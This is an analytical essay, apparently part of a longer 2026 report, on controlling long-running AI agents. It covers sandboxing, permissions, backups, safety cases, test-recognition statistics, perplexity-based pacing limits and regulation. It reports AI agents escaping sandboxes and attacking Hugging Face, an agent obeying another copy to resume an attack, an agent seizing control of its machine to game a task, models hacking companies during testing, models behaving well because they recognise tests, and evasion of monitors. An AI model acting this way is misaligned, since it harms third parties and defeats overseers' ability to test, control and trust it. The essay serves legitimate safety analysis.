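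Developers mostly try to train models both to accept human correction and to act on good values. Jagadeesh and colleagues reward a model both for staying open to redirection and for showing concern for human welfare beyond what the user asks for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, but allows it to object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

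The July attack gives some support to each side. The agent that resumed its attack when another copy told it to was too obedient, since that copy had no authority over it. The agents that refused to take part behaved as agents with good values should. But most of those that recognised a limit crossed it anyway, so either their values were too weak to stop them or they had learned to reason their way around those values.

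One compromise is to let an agent's values stop it from acting but never authorise it to exceed its instructions. In terms of the off-switch game, a mistaken refusal turns a gain of 10 into 0, while a mistaken action can cause a loss of 20. This limits the damage that bad values can do, and if the agent refuses a job, the engineer can still give it to someone else. The compromise suits repair jobs better than work where doing nothing is dangerous, such as running hospital equipment.

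Refusal also leaves other agents free to continue. The agents that left the message board in July did nothing wrong themselves, but none of them reported the attack, and it went on without them. An agent trained to report what it sees might have ended the attack days earlier if OpenAI had given it someone to report to.

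## What limits work without understanding the model?

An agent with no way to reach a database can't delete it, whatever it learned in training. Companies have long restricted employees and ordinary programs this way, because such limits work even on someone with bad intentions. But somebody has to set the limits up correctly, and most of them make the agent less useful.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

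Isolation confines an agent to a sandbox so that it can damage only what is inside. The sandbox has to restrict network connections as well as files, since protecting files doesn't stop an agent from sending out what it reads. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want developers to block internet access by default for models capable of hacking.

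An isolated agent can't look up current documentation, download software or test its work against live services. Isolation also doesn't protect people from faults in the finished work, because a faulty program does damage once somebody installs it, even if it was written in a perfect sandbox.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. This limits which systems it can affect, but someone has to work out in advance what the task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they leave something out. Least privilege also can't prevent the agent from misusing the permissions it does have.

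Those permissions usually take the form of credentials, which are passwords or digital keys that give software access to a system. If a key expires after an hour, a leaked copy is useless the next day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used working passwords they found exposed online. Expired passwords would not have helped them. But a long run needs a separate service to renew its keys, and the work stops if that service fails overnight. Expiry also doesn't limit what the agent does with a key that is still valid.

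### Limits on how much it can spend

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A hard cap on purchases would have limited the loss without anyone having to understand why the agent behaved this way, but it would also have blocked any good purchase above the limit. A spending cap also doesn't prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a database.

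Time limits may also make an agent less likely to do things it isn't allowed to do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox. But a time limit stops some difficult tasks that the agent would have finished with another hour, and it can't prevent damage the agent does in the first minute.

### Undoing changes and stopping the agent

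An agent can often work on a copy of a system, with its changes reaching the real one only after a check or a delay. For example, if an email waits in a queue for an hour, somebody can still cancel it. Delays are a nuisance when the work is urgent, and they help only if a person or a program checks the queue.

Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last good one, if the agent has no access to them. They take up storage, and restoring one discards the good work done since. If an error goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps its backups, every backup contains it. Restoring a backup also can't undo a leak of customer records.

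An external stop is a control outside the agent's reach that ends its process, cancels its keys and closes its connections. It can also be set up so that the run continues only while someone keeps confirming that it should. OpenAI is building a similar control, which would automatically end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. A stop limits only later damage, and it may miss jobs that the agent has already started on other machines. Stopping a run because of a false alarm also wastes work.

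Software outside the agent has to enforce all these limits, because a rule in the prompt relies on the agent following it. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose specifying the permitted behaviour in what they call a behavioural envelope. One layer of software checks the agents' tool calls, data requests and messages against it, and another controls whether the application may add agents or permissions while it runs. If the envelope is too tight, the agent becomes little more than a fixed script. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that the mechanisms can run but not that they would contain a very capable agent.

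### A week with the company database

Suppose the engineer now puts an agent in charge of the customer database for a week. It has to correct misspelt addresses, merge duplicate records and fill in a new field, contact preference, for all 200,000 customers. She gives it these permissions:

- It can read and change a test copy that leaves out payment details.
- It can change the live database only through a gateway, a small program that enforces her rules and saves the old value of everything it changes.
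- Its key to the gateway expires every hour. A separate program renews the key for at most seven days.
- It has no access to backups, email, payment systems or the open internet.

| Action | Rule | Largest loss the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the copy | The agent acts alone | One day's test work, because software replaces the copy every night |
| Correcting addresses | The agent acts alone, for up to 500 customers a day | 500 wrong addresses a day until somebody notices |
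| Merging duplicates | Up to 100 a day, and the old records stay hidden for 30 days before deletion | 100 records wrongly hidden each day, and permanent loss only if nobody notices within 30 days |
| Filling in the new field | The engineer approves the script and makes a backup first | Everything entered since the backup, and the time it takes to restore |
| Using computing power | The agent acts alone, up to $50 a day | $350 for the week |
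| Exporting data, emailing customers or deleting backups | The agent has no credentials for this | None, unless the isolation fails |

Under the address rule, a week of wrong addresses could cost $28,000 if all 3,500 affected customers order something and each parcel sent to the wrong address costs $8. The engineer can reduce this by checking 20 random changes each morning. If all 500 of a day's changes are wrong, she finds out the next morning, and the loss is at most $4,000. If only 25 are wrong, her sample has about a 65 per cent chance of including one, but those mistakes cost at most $200.

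The new field is riskier, because the script has to change every record and the limit of 500 can't apply. The engineer could easily miss a fault when she reads the script, so she can also run it on the copy first and have software confirm that the number of customers is the same and that no other field has changed. That check works regardless of who wrote the script or why, but it doesn't show whether the new values are right.

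The script works in batches of 1,000. The database treats each batch as a transaction, meaning that either all of its changes take effect or none do. Suppose the engineer presses stop after 120,500 records:

1. The gateway refuses any new batch.
2. The database undoes the 500 changes in the unfinished batch. The 120 completed batches remain.
3. Software outside the sandbox cancels the agent's key and shuts the sandbox down, keeping its files and logs.
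4. The engineer decides whether to resume at batch 121 or restore the old values in the first 120,000 records.

None of this relies on the agent to clean up after itself. Until she decides, other programs have to handle a field that is filled in for some customers and empty for the rest. She could have avoided this by running the whole job as one transaction, but that might have blocked other changes to the database while the script ran.

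The rules also don't fully protect privacy. The harness sends the model whatever the agent reads, so the customers' addresses go to the model's developer unless the company runs the model on its own machines. This happens even if the sandbox has no internet access.

### Why limits weaken as agents improve

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed in July. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared service. Such a flaw has no practical effect until agents are skilled enough to find it, so an unchanged sandbox that held last year's agents may fail this year. The report also describes an agent in training that had to save a post with a particular time, which its interface couldn't set. The agent gained full control of its machine to set the time and was rewarded.

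The security changes that OpenAI announced in August start from the assumption that any single program, service or machine may fail:

- High-risk code from models has to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate it from the real machine underneath.
- Two independent layers restrict network access, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines.
- High-risk work gets no internet access, either directly or through another system. It can use only a restricted service that supplies stored copies.
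- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach.
- New tools will let staff halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

As with monitors, a second layer helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. But if both layers failed together in one in 10,000 attempts, and 20,000 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be about 86 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and the layers may be much stronger than this.

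OpenAI says the work has come at significant cost and delayed its research. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and some research projects were waiting for upgrades. OpenAI is also using its own models to test the new barriers continuously, so that the tests can improve as the agents do.

Even perfect barriers would not remove the risk that comes with the access an agent needs to do its job. The database agent is easy to confine because its job is small. An agent that runs the whole billing department needs to send emails, issue refunds and talk to banks, and each of these permissions raises the largest possible loss. Ordinary permissions can also create new risks in combination. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak those records. The number of pairs that somebody should think about grows quickly, from 10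 with five permissions to 190 with 20.

### Proving that an action is safe

Dalrymple, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), wants agents to come with guarantees more like those of an aircraft. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It has to cover known probabilities as well as uncertainty that nobody can put a number on.
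- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof or other guarantee, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every possible input. A weaker one sets a limit, ε, on the chance of breaking the specification:

P(the AI breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

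Part of the engineer's database job would suit this approach. The world model would describe each command's effects on the database, which are exact and well documented. The specification could require that no customer record disappears unless a copy exists for 30 days. A verifier could then reject any script that lacks a proof that it meets the specification. A short, trusted program can check such a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it.

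Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Specifications are harder to formalise when they involve people. "No record disappears" is easy to formalise, but "no customer comes to harm" requires definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once so that a mistake in one matters less. This should work for a chemical plant with a known list of dangerous states, but it's much less convincing for a general assistant that might harm people in ways nobody has listed.

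A proof is also only as reliable as its world model. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe to rely on. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model pessimistic where possible, so that it includes more harmful outcomes than could really occur. Mistakes then tend to block safe actions instead of allowing dangerous ones, though the model still has to include the danger in some form. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can analyse formally, and correct them when they don't match reality. It points to early results on parts of this approach but presents the full approach as a vision.

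The other main objection is that building the model and the proofs takes a lot of work, so a rival who skips it can sell sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues think that systems built this way could stay competitive, and that above some level of risk developers should have to prove safety anyway, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Developers would also have less work to do if AI could write most of the proofs.

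In the original version of its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for using powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA has since revised its thinking, partly because of the pace of AI progress. It was still inviting proposals in August 2026 but expected to support only a small number, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. By then, no published work had shown a general-purpose agent running under a guarantee of this kind.

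### An AI that predicts but has no aims

Bengio proposes a different kind of checker. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, without having any aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced it in 2025, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design and a formal argument for its safety:

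1. Software rewrites the training text so that it separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Only measurements, proofs and the like count as observed facts.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence. If a customer writes that a parcel never came, the predictor has to explain the message, perhaps by a lost parcel or perhaps by a lie. It isn't learning to write such messages itself.
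3. Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It is meant to keep the predictor from learning to steer events.
4. Separate code asks the predictor about each proposed action and blocks those that are too risky.

The blocking rule compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. It blocks an action when:

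ln(odds of harm if it acts) − ln(odds of harm if it does nothing) > α

Suppose α is 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds. If deleting the backups raises the chance of permanent data loss from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the difference is about 3.0 and the rule blocks the deletion. An action that raises the chance of harm from 20 to 40 per cent gives a difference of only about 1.0, so the rule allows it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider situations that are already dangerous.

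A predictor might still come out of training dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with the same training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot needs many wrong answers that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the plot. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says the team has proposed experiments to test these assumptions.

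The argument is much stronger for long plots than for single mistakes. If a plot needs 20 approvals and the predictor has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving each one, the plot succeeds once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Deleting the only backup needs just one wrong approval, which happens once in 100 attempts. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest one-off mistakes from their claim, but such mistakes could cause the engineer serious problems.

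The proposal faces the same objections as guaranteed safe AI. People still have to choose which harms to ask about, although they can describe them in ordinary language instead of mathematics. The predictor's model of the world may also omit an unfamiliar hazard. Bengio and colleagues propose that it decline to answer when it is very uncertain, but they leave open whether the training data would contain enough for it to recognise the hazards that matter. A company would also have to pay for a second capable model and consult it before each risky action, even if, as LawZero says, there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

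The network may also represent a danger that its answers don't reveal. The design reduces this risk by making the predictor reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be mutually consistent, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some internal information may never reach those statements. An agent may hide its plans from the checker, too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that more research is needed on whether such a check could guarantee safety in that case, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require restrictions on how the agent is built.

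Much of the system remains to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the first step, rewriting the training text, but gives no finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover attempts to trick the predictor or the safety of agents built on the predictor. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers and parts of the design, and still described overseeing agents as an expected use of Scientist AI.

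## What evidence should come before longer runs and stronger models?

Each time a company gives agents longer tasks or trains a stronger model to run them, somebody has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pachocki wants AI developers to build up safety cases as their models become more capable.

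### What a safety case would have to show

The engineer needs a more specific claim to argue for than "the agent is safe." She might claim that one version of the agent, with a fixed list of permissions, can work on the sales program unattended for eight hours with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss above $5,000. She would then list the ways such a loss could happen and explain why each is unlikely.

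| Reason | Example | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't do it | It has no route to the customer database | A skilled tester tries to find one and fails | A flaw that only a stronger agent can find |
| Something would stop it in time | A monitor blocks the deletion of backups | The share of planted bad actions that the monitor catches | Reasoning that no longer reveals the plan |
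| She could undo it | She restores yesterday's files | A practice restoration | An error that goes unnoticed until the good backups expire |
| The agent wouldn't do it | It asks before emailing clients | Its behaviour in realistic runs of the same length | An agent that recognises tests |

One solid reason can be enough to rule out a loss. If an agent really has no route to a database, the data is safe from it whatever its aims. But the more access a company gives an agent, the fewer losses it can rule out this way, and the more it has to rely on monitoring and on the agent's behaviour. OpenAI already relies on monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, so those cases get weaker as chain-of-thought monitoring does.

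A safety case covers only the system it describes, so the engineer would have to review it again for a new model, a new permission or a move from eight-hour runs to 24-hour ones. It also needs a critic, because whoever writes it usually wants to go ahead. In his November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki asks developers to agree, by the time future models are first used, on how to search for weaknesses in those models' safety cases.

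Labs normally use a model internally before releasing it, so a safety case completed just before release would come too late for incidents during internal use and testing. When OpenAI gave its staff limited access to the model it had built for very long runs, the model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino also reports that Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own testing, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

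### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose a developer tests an agent in 1,000 realistic runs and none of them goes seriously wrong. If the true chance of a serious failure is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The developer can rule out any p that would make this chance very small, by convention below 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 1000) ≈ 0.003

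If an agent completes 1,000 runs without a serious failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the next 10,000 runs would include about 30 serious failures. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 clean runs aren't enough to establish that. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give an upper bound of 3 ÷ n on the rate of serious failures, so a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each run lasts eight hours, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish these 240,000 hours of work in ten days. A large lab can afford this, but it also has to check the results, because a failure that nobody notices counts as a clean run. If the checks miss half of all serious failures, 1,000 apparently clean runs give a bound of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

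The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Half-hour tests can't give a bound for eight-hour runs, and tests of single agents can't give one for agents that can leave each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Based on this year's incidents, Chan told reporters that labs' published evaluations may not have represented how people actually used the models.

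### Agents that recognise tests

Even a realistic task gives misleading results if the agent recognises it as a test and behaves better because of that. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists the ability to recognise evaluations among the tendencies that undermine control, and describes it as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

The 2026 results described earlier support this. Anthropic found signs that Claude sometimes recognised tests without saying so, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found that whether o3 kept a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. The o3 experiment varied the model's beliefs about the grader, not its belief that it was being tested. But either kind of belief can make a test result a poor guide to how a model will behave in an unattended run.

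A clean record could be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in all of them for that reason. Only the other 100 runs give any information about how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and the developer usually can't tell which runs those are. If all 100 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent, which allows 300 failures in the next 10,000 runs, compared with 30 if all 1,000 tests counted.

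Models' ability to recognise tests can also distort comparisons between them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published misalignment scores from automated audits of four recent Claude models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so its score may reflect better alignment or a better ability to notice audits. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary.

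Developers can make tests more realistic or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also collect evidence from real work, starting with short runs under tight limits and allowing longer ones as the agent completes more runs without failures. The agent may still suspect that someone is watching, but developers would be counting failures that occur in real work.

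### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki's essay of 22 November would make progress itself depend on better evidence. It proposes limits that developers would not cross until they had made specific advances in understanding and monitoring their models. To measure how close a model is to a limit, Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text before post-training:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

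perplexity = eᴸ

n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent, L is 0.69 and perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score after all training is complete.

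| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |

Models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when their loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

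That window may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If the faster rate continued from the November model, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. However, the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

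Loss has some advantages as a warning sign. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. It also tracks how well models can work without written reasoning, which makes them harder to supervise. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity can do more without such reasoning, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this. draganover wants every leading lab to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in its own models.

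The weakest part of the proposal is the condition for going further. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of such a condition, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", which doesn't specify how good the successor has to be. A usable condition would need a number, such as a monitor catching 95 per cent of deliberate underperformance by a model trying to avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring fell far short of that with Astra.

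### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks.

Losses are hard to compare across labs because each lab measures loss on its own code, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the log probabilities of its tokens add up to −90 for both. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 150 has a loss of 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, because labs could report loss per character on a shared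 text. An outside body would have to keep that text out of every lab's training data.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it can make a model far more capable while its loss stays the same. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart in capability. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

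Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best ones. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

A lab could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how training winds down and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab loses almost nothing by doing this, whereas lowering a finished product's scores usually makes it less useful.

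Kaplan's most important objection is that a cap might make models more dangerous. Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, any of which may reward something its designers didn't intend. The audit scores for the four Claude models fit this argument, since the models with stronger pre-training scored better, but they are weak evidence because models can recognize tests. The finding that lower loss makes reasoning harder to monitor is evidence against Kaplan's argument. Kaplan accepts this finding, but expects monitors to improve as models do.

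Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Third-party evaluators working inside the labs would check the results. These measures are harder to game and closer to what a safety case needs, since a model that can evade monitors is a direct threat to an unattended run. But Anthropic hasn't set a numerical limit either. A loss or capability score can at most indicate when a developer should produce stronger evidence of safety, and both companies still have to specify what that evidence is.

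### The argument over pacing

Lab employees backed the wider idea of pacing in their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, although in January he had considered slowing down essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the change to AI's growing role in building AI and to the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

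Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan doesn't halt training. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the failures that researchers need to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

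Labs have slowed down by much less than that. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after agents had again escaped from a test environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in an essay that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the essay names no outside verifier. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

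One serious argument against slowing down much further is that people need strong models to protect systems from other people's AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so if the leading labs stood still for a year, they could lose their lead over models that anyone can modify. Another serious argument is international competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

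Enforcement is also difficult. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that limits on training let better methods pile up unused, so progress would jump if the limits ended or a rival stole the methods. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, or a delay before labs use a new model, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

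The arguments from defence and competition are stronger against a long, general halt than against asking for evidence before a particular use. A lab could train a stronger model to find security flaws and still not let it work unattended for a week until someone has tested it on runs that long. Karpf's objection applies to both, because a lab that judges its own evidence has a stake in the result.

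### What is binding in December 2026

Labs still write most of the rules they follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out which dangerous abilities each company tests for and what safeguards it then requires. Each company can change its own framework. Pachocki wants to turn these frameworks into widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

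California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover models used internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The requirement therefore covers unattended agents inside labs, but only for catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that deleted one company's database would fall far below that threshold.

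The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as does New York's RAISE Act. According to 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer, so they may fall outside these rules. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act already uses to identify the general-purpose models whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

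The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures apply inside the labs, where many of the longest runs take place, but until the standards are published, it is unclear whether they will require monitoring of unattended agents or limit the length of runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei wants legislation to require these evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

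The Singapore Consensus covers unattended agents most directly, but it is a non-binding set of research priorities and explicitly not a policy document. Its companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, interruptibility, monitoring during operation and human oversight, but cautions that some have stronger evidence than others. For work inside labs, the Consensus calls for research on how to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

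A court may provide one such incentive. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what agents did inside a lab, before any customer used them. The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.
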